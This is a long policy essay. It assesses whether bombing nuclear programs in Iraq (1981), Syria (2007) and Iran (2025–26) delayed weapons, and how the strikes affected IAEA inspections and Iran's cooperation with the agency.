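Saddam Hussein told aides in private between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, but his scientists were nowhere near building them. In the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, former State Department official Bennett Ramberg quotes Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's description of the effort as "both directionless and disorganized." Iraq lacked steady political direction and large facilities outside safeguards. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar was under arrest because he had complained about a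 colleague's arrest. In the Belfer Center's October 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq intended to use Osirak to train its scientists for a more suitable, uninspected reactor it might later acquire, not to make plutonium for weapons there.

Saddam brought Jafar back in September 1981, three months after the raid. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq needed a deterrent to hold off Israel and that getting one was now the goal. Iraq then set up a secret weapons program with its own organization and staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam, Braut-Hegghammer wrote in a 2010 article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011).

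With Osirak gone and France unwilling to rebuild it, Iraq's new program had to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was technically harder. Its scientists tried several methods at once, including centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. Braut-Hegghammer found the work grossly inefficient, but she concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade after the raid. Andrew Carpenter and Ulrika Grufman, who summarized her study for a Washington arms control group, quote her judgment that the raid had "mixed effects" and that the most important was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

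Iraq was probably a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War began, so "threshold" needs some qualification. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its engineers had got only one centrifuge to work, though they could build others and planned to install a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb in 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two by 1995. Iraqi scientists also hadn't solved important parts of the weapon's design, such as the shaped explosives that compress the core.

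The date of the change is also slightly uncertain. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the American government's 2004 account of Iraq's weapons programs, as saying that the loss of the reactor and the failure to replace it "compelled" Iraq to pursue secret enrichment "by the mid-1980s". This fits Braut-Hegghammer's account if the organization came first and a serious enrichment effort followed a few years later.

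*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, a skeptical 2005 review by the political scientist Dan Reiter, gives the most striking figures for the program's growth. It reports that Iraq had 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Reiter took the figures from a 2003 CNN interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who had defected, and from Jafar's memoir.

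Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, himself a defector, called him a "professional liar". Albright, who had once written an article with him, decided that he had started to exaggerate. Two former senior American officials, Richard Perle and James Woolsey, defended Hamza. The sums may also be running totals rather than yearly budgets, and a total for the 1980s would be much larger than one for a program that had barely begun. But Imad Khadduri, another scientist from the program and one of Hamza's critics, also recalled "unlimited resources" after the raid. The program clearly expanded a great deal, though the exact multiple is unreliable.

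### Whether the raid bought a decade

Defenders of the raid can accept most of this history. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argues that the raid only set Saddam back, but that this was "just enough of a delay to prevent him from ever acquiring one". In his argument, as in Regev's, the Gulf War and the inspections after it then stopped the program. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated the delay at up to fifteen years. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes President Bill Clinton calling the raid "a really good thing" in retrospect.

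Reiter considers the best version of this argument to be Jeremy Tamsett's, which points out that Iraq lost its plutonium route, had to switch to enrichment and still had not mastered it ten years later. Without the raid, Iraq might have used the money and people that went into enrichment to build secret plutonium reactors instead. Hamza, who supplied the figures for the program's growth, also said Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 if Israel had not attacked.

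Reiter replies that Osirak was poorly suited to making a bomb. Even a very advanced weapon needs about 5 kg of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce 1 kg a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg, while Tamsett assumed 25 kg. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

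Iraq would have had difficulty diverting plutonium undetected. To divert enough for one bomb, Iraqi workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. The reactor would also have used noticeably more fuel than research required, and France supplied the fuel. France wanted to replace that fuel with Caramel, which was enriched to only about 7%, making it useless in a weapon and worse for producing plutonium. Reiter concludes that France would have caught any diversion and cut off the fuel supply, and that unsolved design problems would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 anyway.

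This reply's weak point is that it relies heavily on Saddam caring whether he was caught. After invading Kuwait, he ordered a crash program to turn Iraq's IAEA-supervised reactor fuel into a weapon. It failed, partly because France had delivered only about 12 kg of the promised fuel. Saddam might have had much more to seize if Osirak had run through the 1980s on that original fuel, but no more than he did if France had switched to Caramel fuel.

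Settling the argument would require knowing what Iraq would have done if nobody had bombed it. Its nuclear program might have continued without clear direction, with Jafar in prison and the war against Iran consuming the budget. Iraq might equally have started a secret program in 1983 or 1985, because Iran was a reason to want a bomb whatever Israel did. By Hamza's account, Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one. Or Iraqi engineers might have learned enough at Osirak to build a secret reactor of their own, as Braut-Hegghammer says they hoped to. Iraq would have gotten a bomb sooner in some of these cases than in others, and the evidence doesn't show how likely each one was.

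Braut-Hegghammer's sources show that Saddam reorganized the program within months of the raid and gave the raid as his reason. That is good evidence that the raid changed his behavior in 1981, though scientists who worked on an illegal program also have a motive to describe it as a response to an attack. It is much weaker evidence of what he would have done by 1990 without the raid. Reiter thinks the raid probably led Iraq to turn to a secret program sooner than it otherwise would have, and that level of confidence seems about right.

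Saddam invaded Kuwait for reasons that had little to do with Osirak. Fields thinks Iraq could very possibly have had a nuclear weapons capability by the middle or late 1990s if Saddam had not invaded. In that case the raid would have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but nobody would have made use of the delay. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would, shortly before the bomb was ready, start a war he was bound to lose.

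### Syria after 2007

Syria is better evidence than Iraq that bombing delays a nuclear weapon. Israel destroyed the reactor at Dair Alzour, and nobody has reported finding a replacement. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes an op-ed by Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, who wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed" after the two raids. That may be true of Syria, but it is misleading at best about Iraq, which came back with a larger program.

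But Syria had only about three and a half years to rebuild before the civil war began in March 2011. After that Assad was fighting for survival, and for several years he did not control the area around the reactor. A government in that position was unlikely to build another reactor, whether or not the first had been bombed. Three and a half quiet years are also weak evidence that a country has given up its program. In early 1985, the same length of time after the Osirak raid, an outsider would have seen a ruined reactor and a country still in the NPT, but Iraq had a secret program that inspectors did not uncover until 1991.

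There is some evidence that the raid was enough by itself to end Syria's program, though the civil war makes that impossible to confirm. Inspectors have had access to the Syrian sites since 2024, and the government has cooperated since Assad fell, so a large successor project would probably have come to light by now. Syria had also relied on North Korea to design its reactor. Ramberg concludes from the case only that bombing can end a program "if the target country does not have the scientific capacity to rebuild".

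### Evidence from other attacks

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting historical cases after the Syrian raid. Their first study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested statistically which circumstances made an attack more likely. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers less than earlier writers had supposed. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use a nuclear weapon or become more aggressive once it had one, and they would accept serious consequences to prevent that.

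The second study, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined whether attacks work by looking at 16 of them between 1942 and 2007, separating peacetime attacks from wartime ones. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for weeks without knowing about significant parts of its enrichment program, and inspectors had to destroy those parts afterward.

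Kreps and Fuhrmann also point out that attacks have delayed programs most when the attacker struck well before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is when international law gives the least excuse for striking. A government that waits until it can plausibly claim self-defense will probably find a program that is bigger, better protected and harder to set back. Israel struck early in 1981, which improved its military chances but weakened its legal case.

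Both studies share a problem, which is that states choose whom to bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a summary of their work, argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press supposed, partly because it would do little good. If governments generally reason this way, they bomb the easy targets and leave the hard ones alone. The United States, for instance, considered attacking China's program during the Cold War and decided against it. The average result of the attacks that took place would then overstate what bombing could do to a typical program.

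The choice of targets can also bias the results in the other direction. The 2010 study suggests that states attack the programs that frighten them most. If those programs belong to the most determined governments, which are also the most likely to rebuild, bombing will look less effective than it would be against a less determined government. Sixteen attacks are too few to show which bias is larger. The finding about peacetime delays is even less certain, because Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime attacks, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

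According to a 2012 forecast about Iran, states rarely attack a nuclear program unless they have already fought its owner, and Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. The two countries exchanged fire for the first time in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next year. According to the same forecast, bombing Iran would not work well because Iran had spread its program over many sites, probably had some that nobody knew about, did not depend heavily on foreign help, and had enough trained people to rebuild quickly.

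Reiter was more pessimistic in 2005. He considered Osirak the most successful attack of its kind and thought even it had achieved very little. He also expected later attacks to be harder, because governments had learned from Osirak. After 1981 the Soviet KGB taught Iraq how to disguise and scatter its plants, and how to build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the building's frame standing. Iran and North Korea dispersed and hid their facilities too.

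### Damage estimates for Iran

The American and Israeli bombing of Iran in June 2025 was the first to target a nuclear program that could already enrich uranium on a large scale. Estimates of the damage varied widely from the start.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | June 2025 | Key enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked report) | June 2025 | Sites damaged but not destroyed; a delay of a few months |
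| Israeli intelligence | 2025 | Sites damaged, program not destroyed |
| IAEA | June 2025 | "Enormous damage"; underground damage at Fordow unknown |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | A delay of about two years |
| US intelligence agencies (press report) | July 2026 | Perhaps only six months if Iran had started repairs at once |

The Defense Intelligence Agency is part of the Pentagon, so the estimates of a few months and of two years came from the same department a few weeks apart. Early estimates were partly guesswork. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that nobody could yet assess the underground damage at Fordow. He expected it to be "very significant" because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*.

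The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* gives the most recent figure, six months, citing a New York Times report of 24 July 2026. It is unclear whether this figure applies to the strikes of 2025 or to those of 2026. The estimate is of how fast Iran could have recovered if it had tried, and the agencies that made it believed that Iran had not moved to restart either enrichment or weapons work.

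Nearly eighteen months after the first bombs fell, there is no public evidence that Iran is enriching uranium, so the pause has already lasted longer than the lowest estimates. Defenders of the strikes can fairly count that time as a gain. However, much of it seems to depend on decisions that Iran could reverse. Iran may be holding off because it expects another attack on anything it repairs, because it is in the middle of a war, or because it wants something to bargain with. If so, the delay could end much sooner than one would expect from the physical damage alone.

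### What Iran still has

The three enrichment plants Iran was running in June 2025 are in ruins or close to it. Less is known about the fourth, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that was among the targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't say what the plant's condition was or whether it held any nuclear material. Damage to the workshops in Karaj and Tehran also made it harder for Iran to build new centrifuges.

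The uranium appears to have survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, that 265 to 287 kg of the roughly 440 kg enriched to 60% may be under Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow. The rest, which would be about 75 to 95 kg, may be at Natanz. Nobody has independently confirmed the estimate. Most of the material is uranium hexafluoride in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so a crew with access to the tunnels could move it without heavy equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although it is under constant surveillance.

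The surviving uranium matters more than the ruined plants because it needs so little further enrichment. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 190 units from natural uranium, but a little over two from 60% material if Iran discards leftovers still enriched to 20%. At that rate, the amount the IAEA counts as one bomb's worth would take about 60 units.

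Outside estimates put the output of Iran's better centrifuges at roughly five units of enrichment work a year each. At that rate, a single cascade, a linked group of about 170 machines, could turn 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in about a month. In May 2025 Iran had 102 cascades running at Natanz and Fordow, though many used weaker machines. Bombing could therefore destroy nearly all of Iran's enrichment capacity and still leave enough capacity to make material for a weapon, as long as the 60% uranium remained usable.

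Even with enough uranium for a weapon, Iran would have to turn it from gas into metal, and the bombing damaged its conversion plant at Isfahan. It would also have to build a warhead, and before the war American intelligence agencies thought that fitting one to a missile would take at least a year. A small hidden plant would need working centrifuges, and Iran seems to have saved some. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran has moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a heavily fortified underground complex.

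Expertise is the hardest part of a nuclear program to measure. Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and some of their knowledge may be difficult to replace. But Iran has been training people for decades, and Ramberg found that killing scientists had made no real difference to Iraq's program. In August 2026, Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that "the capability is largely still there", according to a New York Times report cited by Ynet.

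The 2026 war did some further damage to the entrances at Natanz and to plants that make heavy water and yellowcake, but this did not affect the main danger. The war may have done more to change what Iran's leaders want. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader killed on the first day, had publicly denied seeking a bomb. American intelligence agencies believe that his son and successor, Mojtaba, wants one more than his father did, and that the killing strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions. They also think he is interested in a thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile, which would be far harder to build than a crude first bomb.

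Much of this intelligence about Mojtaba Khamenei predates the war, and he has been in hiding since the strike that wounded him. The war put him in charge, but it didn't give him the views he already held. Iranian officials who had long argued that only a nuclear weapon would deter an American or Israeli attack may now be in a stronger position. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports that the case for a weapon may be growing inside Iran as the war goes on. Continued bombing also doesn't seem to be making a negotiated end to the program more likely. American intelligence analysts concluded in July that it probably would not soften Iran's position in talks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

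The strikes have clearly increased the work Iran would have to do to build a nuclear weapon, but they may also have made its leaders more willing to do it. American intelligence agencies said in early 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. If the bombing leads Iran to make that decision, it will have hastened a bomb even though it wrecked the plants. There is no public sign of such a decision so far, but outsiders took ten years to discover the one Saddam Hussein made in 1981.

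### What separates long delays from short ones

A strike's effect on the chance of a bomb (*s* in the earlier calculation) seems to depend on a few conditions. Most come from the work of Fuhrmann and Kreps, Braut-Hegghammer, and Ramberg, and Iran's surviving stockpile adds another.

| Condition | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the program concentrated at one vulnerable site? | Yes | Mostly | No, and some sites were deep underground |
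| Did it depend on foreign suppliers? | Yes, on France | Yes, on North Korea | Much less |
| Did material close to weapons grade survive? | About 12 kg of French fuel, under inspection | None known | Probably most of 440 kg |
| Could the country rebuild by itself? | Partly | Probably not | Yes |
| Did the attackers strike again? | Not until the 1991 war, and then not Israel | No | Yes, after eight months |

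Syria comes closest to meeting all the conditions for a long delay, and Iran meets the fewest. Iraq falls in between, which may be why people still argue about it.

Foreign suppliers can help the attacker by refusing to replace what the bombs destroyed. France refused to rebuild Osirak, which Fuhrmann and Kreps cite as an indirect benefit of the raid. But Iraq continued to buy elsewhere. Reiter lists centrifuge technology from West Germany, an electromagnetic separation plant built by Yugoslavs, and a specialized camera from Japan. A raid can make suppliers reluctant to sell another reactor but fail to stop sales of less conspicuous equipment.

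Technical knowledge affects how determined a country is to rebuild after a strike, as well as how fast it can. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that a country with only the beginnings of a program may decide that starting again isn't worth it. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and it has officials and engineers whose careers depend on rebuilding. She placed Iran in that group in 2011 and warned that an attack could speed up its path to a bomb. As far as anyone outside Iran can tell, that hasn't happened yet. Iraq is a partial exception. It had very little of a program in 1981, but it had oil money and a ruler who saw the raid as a personal affront, and it started again.

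Striking again can make up for some of these weaknesses, but only if the attacker can find what the country has rebuilt. Begin promised in 1981 that Israel would attack again if Iraq rebuilt its reactor. Iraq secretly built something else instead, and Israel never attacked it. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the raid gave outsiders a false sense of security. Ramberg concludes that an attacker has to keep striking unless the target gives up its ambitions or inspectors get in to dismantle what is left, as they did in Iraq after 1991.

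The United States and Israel have shown that they will strike Iran again, which is probably the main reason its known plants are still idle. The threat of more strikes also gives Iran a good reason to put whatever it has saved where bombs can't reach it. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain.

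## What bombing does to inspection

Whatever Iran hides from bombers is also hidden from inspectors. For a year and a half, the IAEA has not entered any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and it can't say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is. Critics of the strikes blame the bombing for this, while the Western governments on the IAEA's Board blame Iran, which is legally bound to admit inspectors and had been shutting them out of parts of its program for years.

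### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA on 25 June 2025, the day after the first war ended, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law a week later. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, by Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a London defense institute, describes the law's conditions for resuming cooperation: assurances about Iran's sovereignty and the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists, and full recognition of a right to enrich uranium. Dolzikova found it unclear who was supposed to give these assurances. The IAEA can't, because it has no power to stop one member from bombing another.

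The suspension was partial in practice, as Iran soon let inspectors return to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power station. On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA reached the Cairo Agreement, which set out a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran took no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association, and declared it void that autumn. On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution requiring Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" and account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by formally terminating the Cairo Agreement.

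The wider war then kept inspectors out of even Bushehr from the end of February 2026 until June. The United States bombed Iran early on 10 June, and later that day the Board passed a resolution calling information and access "essential and urgent". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, complained that the resolution described conditions in his country as though "nothing had happened", Newsday reported.

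Later that month, inspectors seemed close to returning. The United States and Iran had reached an interim deal to end the war, and visits to the enrichment sites were a key part of it, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). The visits did not happen, and on 1 September the agency reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage". By the time the Board met the following week, the two countries were exchanging fire again.

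| Board vote | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran noncompliant | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full compliance and an account of the uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the demands and regretted a year without remedy | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

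The majority against Iran has grown a little while the inspectors' access has shrunk. According to Murphy, Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that his staff had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran has declared 22 facilities. Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia, so inspectors learn nothing about the missing uranium by visiting it.

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News in September that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", but only within a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. At the end of November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again rejected the IAEA's inspection demands and called for condemnation of the strikes, as ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports.

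### What losing continuity of knowledge means

Inspectors can't watch a stock of uranium all the time, so they measure it once and then check that nobody has touched it. They count and weigh the cylinders, analyze samples, and put numbered seals on the valves and doors. Cameras record what happens between visits. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, the old measurement still holds and inspectors need to add only what has changed. The agency calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

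The bookkeeping is simple. Let B be the last verified stock, I everything added since, D everything removed, and E the amount inspectors find at the next count. The material unaccounted for is then:

(B + I − D) − E

For Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, B is about 440.9 kg, an estimate that draws on inspections shortly before the strikes. The agency has no verified figures for the other terms in the formula. Iran may have made more uranium or moved some, the bombs may have destroyed some, and the agency has not counted what remains.

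Small errors matter because the material is so concentrated. The IAEA treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly one bomb's worth. At 60% enrichment, that is about 42 kg of uranium (25 divided by 0.6). Iran's stock was therefore about ten and a half times that amount, which fits Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. If Iran showed inspectors 90% of the stock and told them an American bomb had destroyed the rest, they would have to decide whether to believe that claim about 44 kg of uranium, which is more than one bomb's worth.

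Inspectors could test the story by sampling the rubble, comparing Iran's operating records with each other, and interviewing the people who ran the plants. A burst cylinder leaves traces because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and deposits uranium compounds on nearby surfaces. But samples from a collapsed tunnel won't show whether 44 kg was lost there or only 10 kg.

Inspectors need time to account for a country's nuclear material even when its government wants them to succeed. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991. Its plants had never been bombed and it opened its old production records to the agency, but inspectors still took about two years to satisfy themselves that it had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

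After Iran ended monitoring at its centrifuge workshops in 2021 and 2022, the agency concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors who return can start a new record, but they can't recover everything they missed. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month, and it has now gone more than seventeen months without checking Iran's stock. According to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026), the agency has said that it can no longer carry out its safeguards responsibilities at the declared facilities concerned.

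### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

The IAEA has no earlier inspection record to restore for one plant. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran on the day inspectors were due to visit it.

The agency told member states in its report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was and was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would not admit inspectors or show them the design, according to Reuters. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant part of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats think the plant is in the same tunnels. If both beliefs are correct, Iran may have nearly weapons-grade uranium within walking distance of a plant built to enrich it further.

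The plant could also be an empty hall, since Iran had only just declared it and it may not have had working centrifuges. The tunnels were among the targets in June 2025. One inspection before the bombing could have settled most of this, because a plant needs power, piping and rows of machines that are hard to disguise from an inspector in the room.

### Why a state that fears attack turns inspectors away

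In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main reason rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arming is expensive. Monitoring good enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise also reveals what weapons the state has and where it keeps them, and an enemy can use that information in an attack. The enemy may promise not to, but nobody can enforce that promise, so the commitment problem applies to information as well as to weapons.

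In a simplified version of the model, *a* is the least monitoring that would assure the other side, and *t* is the most the inspected state can tolerate before the added danger outweighs the benefits of a deal. An agreement is possible only if *a* is no greater than *t*.

Bombing increases the amount of inspection the other side needs and reduces the amount the inspected state will accept. To take invented numbers, suppose that before an attack the other side needs inspectors at four sites and the inspected state would accept them at six, so a deal is possible. After the attack, inspectors need to see ten sites because they are searching for material that could be anywhere. The inspected state will now show them only one, because it expects any site it reveals to be bombed.

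Bombing has also changed what inspections can reveal to an attacker. The locations of Natanz and Fordow were publicly known in early 2025, so inspections there gave Israel little new information about where to aim. Inspectors did report how much uranium Iran had and how many centrifuges were running, and the IAEA sends such reports to its member states, which include Israel and the United States. Now the secrecy of its location may be the surviving uranium's best protection. An honest declaration to the IAEA would be close to a target list, even if every inspector kept the information confidential.

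Iran had worried before that monitoring could help attackers. In June 2021 an attack on the centrifuge workshop at Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the agency's cameras there. Iran refused for about six months to let the agency replace them, while it investigated whether the saboteurs had used them. Grossi rejected the idea. Expelling inspectors does not remove what attackers already know about a site's location. Israel bombed the same workshop in 2025, years after the agency had stopped monitoring it.

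The most relevant of Coe and Vaynman's three cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had to accept very intrusive UN inspections, and American intelligence used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the services that protected him. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included those services. UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. Iraq no longer had the weapons programs they were looking for, but full openness would have exposed Saddam to people who wanted him dead.

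The model explains less than it seems to about where the bombs fell in Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow in 2009 using their own intelligence. RUSI notes that Israel justified its 2025 attack with its own intelligence, not the agency's findings. Israel probably could have bombed the main plants even if no inspector had ever seen them.

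Secrecy can also invite an attack, because a government that can't see a program may assume the worst and strike sooner. Inspectors who find nothing can remove a reason to strike. Dolzikova warns that Iran's opacity, especially combined with threats to leave the NPT, could convince the United States and Israel that Iran really does intend to build a weapon. Refusing inspection makes Iran safer only if denying attackers targeting information protects it more than their growing suspicion endangers it. Iran's leaders may reasonably think it does, since they have several hundred kilograms of portable uranium to protect. They have less reason to think so at Isfahan, where American intelligence reportedly watches the tunnel entrance constantly.

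### Iran's accusations against the agency

Iranian officials go further and accuse the IAEA of helping to bring about the attacks. They say its spring 2025 report was politically motivated and gave Israel and the United States an impetus to strike. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the agency and Grossi "fully responsible for this sordid state of affairs" and suggested that Grossi's offer to visit the bombed sites might be malign. Pezeshkian accused the agency of false reporting. Iran also justified the suspension by saying the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

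RUSI finds little merit in most of this. The agency's technical staff had documented the same unanswered questions for years, under several directors. Grossi has repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear installations, including those in Iran, and he had no means of preventing them. The report also said, in Iran's favor, that the agency had "no credible indication" of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear program.

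Dolzikova grants that the Board differs from the agency's experts. It is made up of governments, and one of the four that sponsored the June 2025 finding bombed Iran ten days later. An Iranian official who can't or won't distinguish the experts from the Board can easily treat both as part of the attack.

### What Iran had already stopped showing

Iran was reducing access well before anyone bombed its enrichment plants. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022, after the Board criticized it, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. So the agency already lacked a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges in June 2025, which is a large part of why people now worry about hidden plants.

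The earlier cuts were partly provoked. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran's parliament passed the law behind the February 2021 restrictions days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments considered the head of the old weapons program. Iran blamed Israel for the killing. But the removal of the cameras in 2022 and the end of the Cairo Agreement in 2025 both followed votes rather than military strikes. Iran retaliates by restricting access, and it might well have done so again after the finding of 12 June 2025 even if Israel had not attacked.

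Fear of attack also does little to explain Iran's silence about undeclared sites. In September 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles. Newsday reports that since 2019 Iran has given no "technically credible answers" about where the uranium found at such sites came from or where it is now. These questions concern old activities, and the warehouse's location has been public for years. A more obvious reason for Iran's silence is that a truthful answer could confirm a weapons program it says never existed.

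In November 2026 the four Western governments told the Board that Grossi had repeatedly said there was "no current technical reason" for the lack of access to the bombed sites and that his inspectors were ready. They accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi had told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible" while military operations and threats continued. Najafi also claimed that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, Associated Press).

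These statements don't quite contradict each other, because the Western governments mean that rubble and radiation are no obstacle, while Najafi means that there might be another strike. But inspectors have been working at Bushehr, where a strike landed 350 meters from the reactor in March 2026, so the danger doesn't stop Iran from admitting them when it wants to. The danger also doesn't explain why Iran refused to admit them to the bombed sites during the eight months between the two wars.

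The timing is strong evidence, though, that the bombing contributed to inspectors' loss of access to the enrichment plants. Inspectors were inside Fordow on 14 May 2025 and expected to be at Isfahan on 13 June, but they have not entered an Iranian enrichment plant since. The workshops had been closed to them, and the undeclared sites had gone unexplained, since long before the bombing.

### Syria and Iraq after their raids

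Syria also shut inspectors out after an attack. For years after 2008, it refused to show them sites linked to the destroyed reactor, saying that these were military sites with no connection to nuclear work. A government protecting legitimate military secrets would have said the same, so outsiders could not be certain whether Syria was hiding the remains of a reactor program. After Assad fell, inspectors confirmed that it had been.

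Iran's refusal is just as hard to interpret. Iran may fear another attack, want to preserve the option of a bomb, or be holding back access to use as leverage in the talks. All of these could be true at once. Suspicion can be correct, as it was in Syria, but inspectors may still wait years for access. Assad's government did not let them take samples at some of the related sites until 2024, thirteen years after the Board's finding and referral.

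After the 1981 raid, Iraq hid its enrichment work rather than refuse inspections. It remained in the NPT and continued to receive inspectors at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood. They checked the declared material and found it in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the complex and at secret sites elsewhere. Iraq may have learned from the raid to keep its real program separate from the inspected one.

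Stronger inspection came only after Iraq lost a war. In April 1991 the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its programs to develop nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and gave inspectors the right to go wherever they needed to. Iraq still resisted. That June, guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held another team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents they had found. The inspectors won these confrontations because they had the Council's authority and a large American army behind them.

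The discoveries in Iraq then changed the inspection rules for all countries. In 1992 the Board affirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections and adopted the current rule on declaring new plants early. The agency learned to swab surfaces for microscopic particles, a method it later used to find uranium in Iran and Syria. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol. Force and inspection worked together in Iraq after 1991, as defenders of strikes sometimes say they can, but there the force had a Council mandate and the government had been defeated. Neither was true of the Osirak raid or the attacks on Iran. In Iran's case, Russia and China oppose even the referral, and the government is still bargaining over terms.

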